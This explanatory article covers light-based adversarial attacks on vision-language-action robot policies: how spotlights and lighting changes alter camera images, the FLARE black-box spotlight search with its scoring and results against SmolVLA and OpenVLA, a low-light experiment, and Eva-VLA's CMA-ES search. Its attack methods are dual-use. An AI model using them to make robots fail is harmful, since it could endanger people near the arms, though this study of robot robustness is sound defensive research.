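# Light-based attacks on robot manipulation: spotlights, projected patterns and lighting changes

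## How a robot arm acts on camera images, and what an attack by light is

A light-based attack on a robot arm is a deliberate change to the lighting around the arm that makes it fail at its task. The attacker may use a lamp, a projector, a laser or the room's light switch, and does not have to touch the robot or its software. Such attacks are possible because many current arms use a policy, a learned program that maps camera images (and often a written instruction and the joint positions) to movements. A change in the lighting changes the camera images, which in turn changes the arm's movements.

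Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers take a large model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. This further training is mostly imitation, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. A person steers the robot through a task, the recording pairs the images at each moment with the movement the person made, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces those movements.

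### One attempt, step by step

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) introduced FLARE, a method that searches for harmful spotlight settings. In one simple physical task, a small six-axis arm has to pick up a red ball and drop it into a black bin. A webcam in front of the arm (the third-person camera) records the whole workspace, and a second camera (the wrist camera) is mounted on the arm near the gripper. To teach the task, operators steered the arm by remote control through 50 successful attempts, with the ball starting in one of four places.

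An attempt begins with one image from each camera. The software resizes the images and passes them to the policy with the instruction and the current state of the arm. The policy returns a chunk of 50 actions, each a short command to the arm. The control system runs at 30 commands a second, so a full chunk covers about 1.7 seconds of movement. The process then repeats with new images until the ball is in the bin or the 15-second time limit is reached.

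How often the robot takes new images depends on the policy and on how its users run it. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the policies from the ball experiment. In its tests, the real arms finished all 50 actions before taking new images, which gives about nine sets of images in a 15-second attempt. In simulation, the policy received new images after every action. The policy in *OpenVLA* (2024) outputs one action at a time, about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. According to *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026), OpenVLA computes each action from the current image and the instruction alone, with no memory of earlier images or actions.

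### Why a small error can grow

When a robot arm makes a wrong movement, the mistake changes the next camera image, whereas an image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose coloured light sends the arm's first movement two centimetres to the left of the ball. The wrist camera then records the ball from an angle that is rare in the training recordings, because all 50 show an operator succeeding. The policy has learned from few examples of this view, so its next movement is likely to be worse and to lead to an even less familiar view.

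In their survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this feedback, in which an error in the observation causes an error in the action, and that causes a further error in the observation. They conclude that the size of the change in the image is a poor guide to the harm, and that tests should record how far the arm strays, whether it collides with anything and the final state of the scene. Studies of light attacks therefore often report a trajectory error, the distance between the gripper's path under attack and its path in normal light.

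Errors need not grow, because the same loop also allows correction. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports both outcomes among policies tested on a two-armed robot. π0 failed to grasp a green pepper and tried again. RDT-1B missed a bowl and went on pouring ingredients into empty space, which the paper attributes to relying too much on joint positions and too little on the images. But correction requires a usable next image, and a lamp that stays on spoils that image too, which is a reason to expect steady light to do more damage than a single disturbance of the same strength. Long chunks make this worse in one respect, because the robot moves further on each spoiled image before it uses a new one.

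### The policies that recur, and their cameras

Seven policies appear repeatedly in the lighting experiments. Five are VLA models. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are smaller, and in the comparisons here researchers trained them from scratch on recordings of the task. "Flow matching" and "diffusion" in the table are related techniques that start from random numbers and refine them in steps into a sequence of actions.

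| Policy | What it is | Cameras | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | VLA model with 7 billion parameters; one action per image | One third-person camera | *OpenVLA* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA after a different fine-tuning, with several actions per chunk | Third-person and wrist; a version without the wrist camera also exists | Kim and colleagues |
| π0 | VLA model with 3.3 billion parameters; flow matching | Up to three images; third-person and wrist on the LIBERO tasks | Shukor and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
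| π0.5 | Successor to π0; chunks of 50 actions | Third-person and wrist in the ball experiment | Watanabe and colleagues |
| SmolVLA | Small VLA model, 450 million parameters in its main version; chunks of 50 actions | Top and wrist, or top and side, in its developers' tests; third-person and wrist in the ball experiment | Shukor and colleagues; Watanabe and colleagues |
| ACT | About 80 million parameters; outputs chunks of actions | One overhead and two wrist cameras on a two-armed robot | Shukor and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
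| Diffusion Policy | Produces its actions by diffusion | One third-person camera on LIBERO; one overhead and two wrist cameras on the two-armed robot | Kim and colleagues |

A light that ruins the image from a camera across the table may leave the wrist camera's close-up usable. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difference between policies under changed lighting to the wrist camera. A result for OpenVLA, which has one fixed view, therefore can't be assumed to hold for a policy that also uses a wrist camera.

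### LIBERO and the success rate

Most of the numbers come from LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks for a single arm. Four of its suites are commonly used, each with ten tasks and 500 training demonstrations. Spatial varies the layout of the objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the arm has to achieve, and Long (also called LIBERO-10) has tasks that combine several steps.

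The standard measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. LIBERO gives no partial credit, so an arm that grasps the object but drops it just short of the basket scores the same as an arm that never moves. Some researchers do give partial credit in tests on real robots. Shukor and colleagues award half a point for grasping a cube and half for placing it, so a "success rate" of 75% on their real arm does not necessarily mean that it completed the task in three out of four attempts.

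A success rate under attack means little without the rate in normal light from the same set-up, because the normal-light rate varies between set-ups. OpenVLA completed 88.4% of attempts on LIBERO-Object in Kim and colleagues' table, but 64.8% in Watanabe and colleagues' normal-light runs. Watanabe and colleagues had switched on shadows and reflections, which LIBERO leaves off by default. That may explain part of the gap, although OpenVLA still reached 84.0% on LIBERO-Spatial with the same rendering.

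The other caution is that success rates measured over few attempts are imprecise. Researchers commonly run 500 attempts per suite in simulation, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Attempts on a real arm take time and supervision, so researchers make fewer of them. Watanabe and colleagues made 40 per condition in the ball task, which gives a margin of up to 15 points. A fall from 80% to zero is too large to be chance, but a ten-point difference between two defences could be.

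### What makes a change of light an attack

An adversarial attack is a change to a learned model's input, chosen to make the model err. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file or the data stream between camera and policy and can set every pixel separately, often changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. This requires access to the robot's computer or network. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something in the world that the camera then records. This doesn't require such access, but it gives the attacker much coarser control, because the change has to work despite the distance, the viewing angle, the movement of the arm and the camera's automatic brightness adjustment.

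Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights or its gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the error most. A black-box attack uses only behaviour observable from outside. An attacker can also fall in between, for instance by knowing the model's architecture but not its weights. Watanabe and colleagues assume a strict black-box attacker, who has no access to the model's architecture, weights, gradients or training data.

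"Black-box" describes an attacker's access to the model, and a black-box attacker can still need access to the robot and its surroundings. FLARE scores each lamp setting partly by how far the gripper departs from its normal path, so someone must run the arm, or a simulated copy of it, under hundreds of settings and record where the gripper goes. For light-based attacks, the access needed to the robot and its surroundings depends on which of four methods the attacker chooses.

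The simplest light-based attack is a lamp aimed at the workspace. The attacker has to place the lamp close enough to colour the table and aim it once. In the spotlight attack of Watanabe and colleagues, the attacker chooses the lamp's colour, brightness, height and beam width, then leaves it unchanged for every later attempt. In their physical set-up, the lamp stood outside the camera's field of view.

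An attacker can use a projector to cast a pattern of different colours on an object instead of an even tint. The projector needs a clear line to the object's surface and has to stay aligned with it, which gets harder once the gripper lifts and moves the object. Researchers tried such patterns on image recognition systems before anyone tried them on robot arms.

An attacker can shine light directly into the camera lens instead of onto the scene. This requires a line of sight to the camera but no access to the table, and the light can come from a distant laser or projector. A fixed third-person camera is easier to target than a wrist camera, which moves with the arm, so that a beam from one spot enters its lens only part of the time.

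Changing the room light is the easiest light-based attack because it requires only access to the switch or blinds, or control over a networked bulb. It affects all cameras at once, but the attacker has little choice of effect. Ordinary changes in room light also occur every evening.

Liu and colleagues classify attacks by light as corrupted sensor signals, separate from attacks in which a camera correctly reads a misleading sign or label. This classification fits a beam shone into the lens well but is less suited to a lamp that lights the table red. In that case the camera is working properly and records the scene accurately, so a check for camera faults would find nothing.

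### Three questions that need separate answers

A policy can fail in unfamiliar light without any attacker, because the images it receives in use differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. Fei and colleagues varied the brightness, direction, colour and shadows of the light in LIBERO and found that some policies were hardly affected while others failed almost completely. Low sun through a window can cause the same collision as a lamp planted by an attacker. Liu and colleagues separate safety, which includes unintended failures, from security, which concerns deliberate ones.

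Whether an attacker can find a light that makes the policy fail depends on how the policy performs in the worst case. A policy might cope with nearly all lighting and still fail under one rare combination of colour and angle that only a search would find. FLARE found settings that reduced SmolVLA's success in simulation to zero. Measuring what the search contributed requires a comparison with randomly set lamps, because if most random settings already defeat the policy, the search adds little. Watanabe and colleagues themselves lean towards this reading and attribute the weakness more to poor generalisation than to the sophistication of the attack.

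Making a robot fail does not show that an attacker can choose what it does instead, which is much harder. The FLARE score rewards distance from the normal path and failure of the task, but it has no term for sending the gripper to a particular place or object. The physical results look undirected, as this would suggest. In a version of the task where the instruction named either a red or a blue ball to pick, the spotlight cut the success rate of an undefended SmolVLA from 78.8% to 21.3% over 80 attempts. The arm grasped the wrong ball in only 22.2% of the failures, about 14 out of 63. Those 14 are not evidence of control, because nobody was trying to produce them. To show control, an attacker would have to name the wrong outcome in advance and then cause it with light.

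## What the camera records when the light changes

A policy receives an image in which each pixel is three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A lamp can mislead the policy only by changing those numbers. How much they change depends on the lamp, the surfaces it lights and the camera's automatic corrections.

### From lamp to pixel

The value of a camera's colour channel depends on how much light the lamp emits at each wavelength, how much of that light the surface reflects, and how sensitive the channel is to that wavelength. *Invariant Descriptors for Intrinsic Reflectance Optimization* (2022) uses a standard formula for this.

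 Written as a sum over all wavelengths λ, the value of channel c is:

I(c) = m × Σ E(λ) · S(λ) · R(c, λ)

E is the lamp's spectrum, S the surface's reflectance and R the sensor's sensitivity. The factor m depends on the angle at which the light meets the surface. If each channel responds only to a narrow band of wavelengths, the sum reduces to one multiplication per channel, with e for the light and s for the surface:

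I(c) = m × e(c) × s(c)

Real channels overlap, so this short version is approximate, but it is good enough to show what a coloured lamp does. In this example, a red ball and a blue ball both face the lamp, so m is 1. The three numbers in each bracket are the red, green and blue values.

| | Reflectance | Recorded under white light (1, 1, 1) | Recorded under a red lamp (1, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
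| Red ball | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.005, 0.005) |
| Blue ball | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.005, 0.04) |

Under white light, the strongest channel identifies each ball. Under the red lamp, red is the strongest channel for both, and the balls differ mainly in how bright they are in that channel, where the red ball is eight times brighter. The blue ball also has a small blue value, 0.04. A lamp with no green or blue output would reduce this to zero, and the balls would then differ only in brightness.

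Brightness is a poor substitute for colour because it also depends on where the ball lies. If a red ball receives an eighth of the lamp's light, the camera records 0.1 in the red channel, the same as for a fully lit blue ball. A policy told to pick up the red ball may then have little information to distinguish the two, but it won't necessarily pick up the blue one. In the two-ball test of Watanabe and colleagues, the undefended versions of SmolVLA and π0.5 grasped the wrong ball in a minority of their failures under the spotlight.

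The example assumes that the red lamp is the only light. In a real room, other light usually remains, and the camera records the sum. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) models this other light as a fixed offset at each pixel in a projector attack. If white room light at 9% of the lamp's red strength also reaches the balls, blue becomes the strongest channel of the blue ball again. To make both balls record as red, the lamp has to be about twelve times as strong as the room light. A weaker lamp still shifts the colours away from those in the training recordings, which may be enough to cause a failure.

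### Shadows, highlights and lost detail

The angle factor m is largest where a surface faces the lamp, and falls to half that value on a matt surface tilted by 60 degrees. Where an object blocks the lamp completely, only the other light in the room remains, so a shadow cast by a red lamp in a white-lit room differs from its surroundings in colour as well as brightness. The arm also casts such shadows, which move across the table with it.

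Shiny surfaces add highlights. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) uses a formula with one part for light coloured by the material, as in the formula above, and another for light reflected directly off the surface. The second part does not include the material's reflectance, so a highlight has the colour of the lamp. A blue ball has a white highlight under a white lamp and a red highlight under a red lamp.

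A sensor also has a maximum value, and anything brighter is recorded as that maximum, which is called clipping. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), a paper on physical test rigs for AI methods, models it as min{1, x}. Clipping changes colours because the channels reach the maximum at different brightness levels. At five times the proper exposure, the red ball would be (4, 0.5, 0.5) without clipping, but the camera records (1, 0.5, 0.5), which is pink. At ten times, it records both balls as (1, 1, 1), which is white. White light alone can therefore erase the difference between the balls if it is bright enough and the camera does not compensate, and no later processing of that image can restore the difference.

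The last step before storage is gamma encoding, a curve that gives dark tones a larger share of the available values. With the common exponent of 2.2, halving the light lowers the stored value to about 73% of what it was. Under the red lamp, the curve also raises the blue ball's blue channel from 0.04 to 0.23, compared with 0.35 for its red channel, so the stored image keeps more of a colour cue than you would expect from the unencoded values.

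Software that imitates a lighting change needs to account for gamma encoding, because halving the stored values is equivalent to reducing the light to about 22%, not 50%. *LEGS* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot on rendered images, does this by converting the stored colours back to quantities of light, applying the colour correction and then encoding them again.

### Automatic exposure and white balance

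Most cameras adjust themselves to the scene. Classical automatic exposure keeps the average brightness of the image near a target, for example 50% of the range, as Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, describe. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-guided Multi-view Exposure Bracketing for HDR Robot Vision*, give the rule for their robot's cameras:

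new exposure = old exposure × target average ÷ measured average

Exposure settings have to stay within the limits of the camera hardware. One system first lengthens the exposure time, up to about 50 milliseconds, and then raises the gain, the electronic amplification of the signal. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) reports that in dim light, long exposures cause motion blur and high gain adds noise.

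If the light in a room falls to a tenth of its original level everywhere, the average brightness of the image also falls to a tenth. The camera responds by raising its exposure tenfold, which returns every pixel to its old value, apart from added noise or blur. A single multiplier is enough because uniform dimming doesn't change the brightness ratios between parts of the scene.

White balance similarly corrects for colour. The camera estimates the colour of the light and multiplies each channel to cancel it. In *CLCC* (2021), a paper on estimating the colour of light, the multipliers are green ÷ red for the red channel, 1 for green and green ÷ blue for the blue channel. For the red lamp in the example, they are 0.05, 1 and 1. The red ball becomes (0.04, 0.005, 0.005) and the blue ball (0.005, 0.005, 0.04). These are the white-light colours at a twentieth of the brightness, which a longer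 exposure could restore. So a camera could in principle undo even a strong red tint if the tint covers the whole scene and enough green and blue light reaches the sensor to be distinguished from noise.

### Why a spotlight is different

Suppose a spotlight covers 10% of the image and makes that part 20 times brighter. If the old average was 1, the new average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, so the camera cuts its exposure by a factor of 2.9. The unlit 90% of the image drops to about a third of its former brightness, while the spot is still almost seven times brighter than before. Anything in the spot that was previously recorded above about 15% of the maximum now clips.

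The cut is smaller if much of the spot clips, because the camera can't measure how far those pixels exceed the maximum. For a uniform table that normally records at 20% of the maximum, the cut would settle at a factor of 1.8 rather than 2.9. The unlit part would then keep 56% of its brightness, and the spot would be featureless white. The camera can't restore both parts in either case, because applying the same multiplier to both leaves the 20-to-1 ratio between them unchanged.

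White balance fails in the same way. If the camera corrects for a red spotlight, a sheet of white paper outside the spot turns strong cyan (0.05, 1, 1). If it corrects for the room light, the spot stays red. *Auto White-Balance Correction for Mixed-Illuminant Scenes* (2021) shows that this can happen without an attacker, in an ordinary scene lit by indoor lamps on one side and outdoor light on the other, where the usual correction leaves a reddish or bluish tint.

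An automatic camera can therefore spread the effect of a local light over the whole image. A lamp aimed at an empty patch of table may darken or tint a ball outside its beam. This follows from the arithmetic, but measuring how much it matters to a policy would require a test with the camera settings first locked and then automatic. Watanabe and colleagues left both automatic controls on during their physical tests, and the spotlight still sharply reduced the success of the undefended policies. They did not repeat the tests with the controls off, so we can't tell from their results whether the controls helped the robot or the attacker.

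The controls also take time to react. *Generic Camera Attribute Control using Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes gain controls that change by at most one step between consecutive frames, to keep the brightness from oscillating. The camera has time to adjust to a lamp that stays on, but not to one that switches on during a movement. Flicker causes a further problem in rolling-shutter sensors, which read the image row by row.

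### A room eleven times darker

Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured the effect of changing only the room light. He used an SO-101 arm, the type Watanabe and colleagues used in their physical tests, with a fixed front camera and a wrist camera. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball into a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained ACT, SmolVLA, Diffusion Policy and π0.5 on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit office.

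Each policy made ten attempts in normal light and ten in low light, from the same ten ball positions, for a total of 80. For the low-light attempts, Cowling switched off the lamps and screened the windows. The light on the workspace fell from an average of 519 lux to 45.

The four policies together succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light, a change of −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −23 to +19). ACT went from five successes to four, SmolVLA from two to one and Diffusion Policy from six to seven, while π0.5 had seven in both. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that low light lowers the average success rate by at least 20 points and a 19% probability that it lowers it by at least 10, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect.

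The recorded video explains why so little changed.

| Measurement | Training recordings | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the workspace (lux) | about 500 | 519 | 45 |
| Front camera, mean brightness (0–255) | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
| Wrist camera, mean brightness (0–255) | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Front camera, colour saturation | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
| Wrist camera, contrast | 40.3 | 34.3 | 31.6 |

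In low light, the front camera's image was only 3% darker and the wrist camera's was 19% darker. After correcting for gamma encoding, Cowling estimates that the images lost about 7% and 38% of their light, respectively, although the light at both cameras had fallen about tenfold. He found no sign of added motion blur. Both cameras were on automatic exposure and white balance when he read their settings after the experiment.

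The result is good evidence that a common, cheap set-up can run in a much darker room without a collapse in success. It does not show that the four policies tolerate dark images, because they never received any. The images and settings strongly suggest that the cameras' automatic controls compensated for the darker room, but Cowling did not lock the exposure for comparison.

The experiment has other limits. With ten attempts per policy and light level, even a true fall from 70% to 40% would reach statistical significance only about 12% of the time. SmolVLA succeeded so rarely in normal light that it had little room to get worse. All normal-light attempts took place on one day and all low-light attempts on the next, so the effect of light can't be separated from any other difference between the days. Cowling scored the attempts himself and knew which condition he was scoring.

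Results from such small blocks are noisy. Cowling accidentally repeated Diffusion Policy's ten low-light attempts ten minutes after the first run. The policy succeeded seven times in each run, but the two runs had the same outcome at only six of the ten ball positions, about what chance would produce.

Most importantly for light-based attacks, the low light was fairly even. Cowling did not test a spotlight, hard shadows, glare, flicker or light brighter than in training. His result is compatible with the spotlight results because a single multiplier can largely correct for a fairly even drop in light but not for a spotlight. Cowling founded the robotics company fysical ai and reports no outside funding or competing interests. He has published the recordings and analysis code, so others can check the image measurements.

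### Why lux is not enough

Lux measures the light that falls on a surface, weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. A lux reading is one number for one place, so it leaves out the light's colour and how evenly it is spread. A red lamp and a white lamp can give the same reading but very different images. The camera also makes its own adjustments before the policy receives the image.

In his normal-light attempts, Cowling matched the light to the training recordings in lux, but the front camera's images were warmer and 47% more saturated than those recordings. The low-light images, taken at less than a tenth of the lux, were closer to the training recordings in colour. A researcher who logged only lux would have concluded that low light was the unfamiliar condition when, at least for the front camera, it was normal light.

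Cowling therefore advises researchers to report the camera settings, including exposure mode, gain and white balance, and to compare the brightness and colour of test images with those of the training recordings. The settings can reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera. He also advises against changing them between training and testing, even to fix a mistake. His own front camera's flicker filter was set for 60 Hz mains in a country with 50 Hz mains, but correcting it would have made the test images less like those used to train the policies.

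Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training value, and reporting this, to measure how well the policy itself copes with a change of light. Simulated tests usually change the rendered image directly, without a camera's automatic adjustments. He suggests this may partly explain why lighting changes are so harmful in some simulated benchmarks.

Locking the camera's settings is less clearly the right choice for a robot in daily use. *LEGS* locked exposure and white balance to keep its colour correction valid, and lists the resulting sensitivity to unfamiliar lighting among its limitations. Gamache and colleagues compared exposure methods on a different task, using software that tracks a moving camera's position outdoors. With exposure fixed at the start of each route, the software completed 40 of 59 routes without losing its position, against 31 with classical automatic exposure.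 But its position estimates were more accurate with automatic exposure, and the methods that changed exposure abruptly were among the least reliable. These results may not carry over to a robot arm, because the software has to match each image to earlier ones and many robot policies do not.

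## Finding a spotlight that makes the arm fail

An attacker can vary a spotlight's colour, brightness, height and beam width, which combine into far more settings than anyone could try by hand. FLARE, a method by Watanabe and colleagues, automates the search in simulation. It lights the scene with one setting, runs the policy, scores how badly the arm went wrong, and uses the scores so far to pick the next setting.

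### What the attacker controls

The assumed attacker can place the lamp anywhere in the robot's workspace but can't adjust it afterwards, and so can't respond to what the arm does.

The search varies six numbers.

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| Hue | The kind of colour, over the full range |
| Saturation | The purity of the colour, from white to fully coloured |
| Value | The brightness of the colour |
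| Intensity | The strength of the lamp |
| Height | The lamp's vertical position, from 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Cutoff angle | The angle at which the beam ends |

Some of these parameters overlap. Value and intensity both affect the light's brightness, and height and cutoff angle together set the size of the lit circle. If the angle is measured from the centre of the beam, a lamp 1 metre above the table with a cutoff of 36 degrees lights a circle about 73 centimetres in radius, and so does a lamp at 2 metres with a cutoff of 20 degrees. But the lower lamp casts longer shadows near the edge of the circle.

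The search does not vary the lamp's horizontal position, although the assumed attacker could choose it, so it might miss a more harmful position to one side. The search also does not penalize conspicuous light, so it may select a lamp that everyone in the room would notice.

### Scoring one attempt

The score compares two runs of the same task, one in normal light and one under the spotlight. At each step, the software measures the gap, the straight-line distance between the gripper's positions in the two runs. The score for one attempt is:

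score = mean gap + 2 × final gap + 5 if the task fails

Each lamp's score is the average over all attempts made under it, and the search looks for the lamp with the highest score.

Watanabe and colleagues give the weights 2 and 5 but not the unit of distance, which affects how much the failure term counts. Suppose the mean gap is 30 centimetres, the final gap is 80 centimetres and the task fails. With distances in metres, the score is 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 + 5 = 6.9, and the failure term makes up 72% of it. With distances in centimetres, the score is 30 + 2 × 80 + 5 = 195, and the failure term makes up less than 3%.

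The choice of unit can change which lamp ranks first. In the invented example below, each lamp is tried five times. Lamp A makes four attempts fail, with a mean gap of 10 centimetres and a final gap of 20. Lamp B makes only three fail, but with the larger gaps from the example above. In every successful attempt, the mean gap is 5 centimetres and the final gap is 2.

| | Failures | Average score in metres | Average score in centimetres |
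|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 4 of 5 | 4.4 | 45.8 |
| Lamp B | 3 of 5 | 4.2 | 120.6 |

If distance is measured in metres, the lamp that causes more failures scores better, but in centimetres the lamp that sends the arm further off course scores much better. The unit was probably metres, because lamp heights from 0.5 to 3.0 make little sense in centimetres. If so, the search prioritises lamps that make every task fail, and distance mainly decides between lamps that already do.

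The gap also depends on timing. If the arm follows its normal path one second late, there is a gap at nearly every step, even though the arm goes nowhere unusual. If the arm freezes, the gap is as large as the distance it should have covered. A high score could therefore mean that the arm stood still or that it swept across the table, which is much more dangerous to anyone nearby.

### Choosing the next lamp

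FLARE chooses its lamps with a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a general method for finding good settings when each test is expensive. Shuhei Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, explains how it works. (He is not one of FLARE's authors.) Applied to lamps, the procedure is as follows:

1. Try a number of random lamps and record their scores. FLARE starts with 50.
2. Split all the lamps tried so far into a small group with the highest scores and a larger group with the rest.
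3. For each group, build a density, a smooth curve that is high where the group's settings cluster and low where it has few.
4. Draw some candidate lamps from the high-scoring group's density. Keep the candidate with the largest ratio of the high-scoring density to the low-scoring density.
5. Run the arm under that lamp, add the result to the records and return to step 2. FLARE stops after 300 lamps.

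Suppose the software has tried 60 lamps and puts the top 15%, nine lamps, in the high-scoring group. Red lamps make up 6/9 of that group and 10/51 of the rest, a ratio of 3.4. Blue lamps make up 1/9 and 14/51, a ratio of 0.4, so the next lamp will probably be red. The real method uses smooth curves over all six settings instead of colour names.

The procedure needs no weights or gradients, but Shuhei Watanabe explains that TPE tends to search close to settings that have already scored well and can be slow to find a better region elsewhere. On one standard test problem, it found the best region after about 100 trials with one rule for splitting the groups, but needed about 500 with another. FLARE's 300 trials may therefore miss the worst possible lamp.

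Running all ten tasks of a LIBERO suite under every lamp would take too long, so Watanabe and colleagues divide each suite into two sets of five tasks and alternate between them. They say this also keeps the search from finding a lamp that works only on particular tasks. But the search then compares scores from different tasks, so a mediocre lamp tried on the five harder tasks can outscore a better one tried on the five easier tasks. The final evaluation also uses the same ten tasks as the search, so it does not show whether a lamp works on new tasks.

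The search took 4 to 11 hours on a single workstation graphics card for the Spatial and Object suites, and 13 to 14 hours for LIBERO-10, whose attempts can last about twice as long.

### What the lamps did to SmolVLA

The main target in simulation was SmolVLA, which Watanabe and colleagues trained on LIBERO for 200,000 steps without altering the images. They ran 500 attempts per suite in each of three conditions: normal light, random lighting and optimised lighting. They drew a new lamp at random for every attempt in the random condition and used the setting the search had found in the optimised one.

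| Suite | Normal light | Random lighting | Optimised lighting | Share of the loss that random lighting causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 81% |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 91% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 62% |

The paper gives the normal-light rate for Spatial as 83.0% in its main results and 81.2% in a later table, but the share in the last column is 81% with either figure. With no successes in 500 attempts, the true success rate under the optimised lamp is almost certainly below 1%.

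The last column divides the fall in success under random lighting by the fall under optimised lighting. On Object, random lighting causes nine-tenths of the fall that optimised lighting does. Under random lighting, the arm still succeeds 77 times on Spatial, 39 times on Object and 112 times on LIBERO-10, and the search turns these successes into failures.

Those remaining successes could mean that each random lamp leaves the policy a small chance of success, or that most lamps stop it completely while a few do nothing. The data don't show which is true, because each random lamp was on for only one attempt. If the second explanation is right, about 38% of random lamps on LIBERO-10 are harmless, and an attacker wouldn't need an elaborate search, because trying three lamps would give a 94% chance of finding at least one that stops the robot every time.

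The paper's comparison also favors the search, because it sets the best of 300 lamps against the average random lamp. To measure what TPE itself contributes, Watanabe and colleagues would have to compare that best lamp with the best of 300 random lamps. The 50 random lamps at the start of the search may already include one that reduces success to zero.

### How far the arm strays

The search has a clearer effect on the trajectory error. Watanabe and colleagues calculate this error only for attempts that succeed in normal light and fail under the lamp, so attempts that a weak lamp didn't disturb don't lower the figures for random lighting.

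| Suite | Mean gap, random | Mean gap, optimised | Largest gap, random | Largest gap, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 12.0 cm | 22.3 cm | 37.6 cm | 67.6 cm |
| Object | 18.3 cm | 29.1 cm | 54.7 cm | 88.3 cm |
| LIBERO-10 | 18.5 cm | 36.3 cm | 61.6 cm | 115.5 cm |

The optimised lamps produce gaps 1.6 to 2 times as large as the random ones. The score rewards larger gaps, so this is good evidence that the search works as intended. The gap also matters more than the success rate to someone concerned about collisions, because the success rate doesn't measure how far the arm strays.

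The 115.5 centimetres is the largest gap at any moment in any attempt, so it isn't a good guide to a typical failure. Some of the gap would occur without a lamp, because a failed attempt differs from a successful one whatever caused the failure. The paper gives no trajectory error for repeated runs in normal light, but a version of SmolVLA trained on altered colours provides a rough baseline. It succeeded about as often under the lamps as in normal light, so most of its failures probably had other causes. In those failures, the mean gap was still 4 to 9 centimetres, and the largest was 64 centimetres. Compared with this baseline, the largest gaps under random lighting are unremarkable on Object and LIBERO-10, while those under optimised lighting are well above it.

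Watanabe and colleagues also repeated the search leaving out one part of the score each time. All three reduced versions still cut the success rate to 0.0%. The mean gap was 27.3 to 27.8 centimetres, compared with 29.1 for the full score, and the largest gap was 87.5 to 88.0, compared with 88.3. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that the full score strikes the best balance. The differences are small, the search begins with random lamps, and the paper reports no repeated searches with the same score that would show how much the result varies by chance. It is safer to conclude that the exact score hardly matters against this policy. A lamp that drives the gripper far from its normal path also makes the task fail, even when the score has no failure term.

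### OpenVLA

The optimised lamps also made OpenVLA fail, though less consistently. Its success rate fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on Spatial, from 64.8% to 11.2% on Object and from 54.8% to 10.4% on LIBERO-10. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA themselves but used public versions of OpenVLA that other researchers had trained on LIBERO, so their own training isn't the only cause of the weakness.

The paper has no random-lighting results for OpenVLA, so we can't tell how much of the fall required a search. It is also unclear whether the search ran again on OpenVLA or the lamps came from the search on SmolVLA. The second case would be more worrying, because an attacker could find a harmful lamp on one policy and use it against another without running the other policy.

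### A second search, with a different result

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, ran a similar search and revised the paper in March 2026. Their light is a soft-edged round patch, brightest in the middle. Its strength at a point z is:

L(z) = I × exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ²)

The search varies the patch's centre (x and y), spread σ and intensity I, but not its colour. At a distance σ from the centre, the light has about 61% of its full strength, and at twice that distance about 14%. The researchers limited the patch's strength to exclude images that are too bright or too dark to use.

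Liu, Ruan and colleagues base their score on the policy's commands instead of the gripper's position. At each step, the software uses cosine similarity to compare the seven-number action under the changed light with the action in normal light. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The score rises as the similarity falls, and a failed task adds a large bonus. They include the bonus because an arm can often complete a task in several ways, so an unusual movement isn't necessarily a mistake.

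The search uses CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy). It starts with a bell-shaped distribution of possible settings and draws ten from it. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the most harmful of the ten and draws again, trying 500 settings over 50 rounds. The search produces a region of harmful settings rather than a single one.

The table shows the average failure rate over the four LIBERO suites. (UniVLA is a VLA model that learns partly from internet videos without recorded robot actions.)

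| Policy | Normal light | Random light | Optimised light | Share of the loss that random light causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 38.0% | 63.0% | 37% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 49% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | about a tenth |

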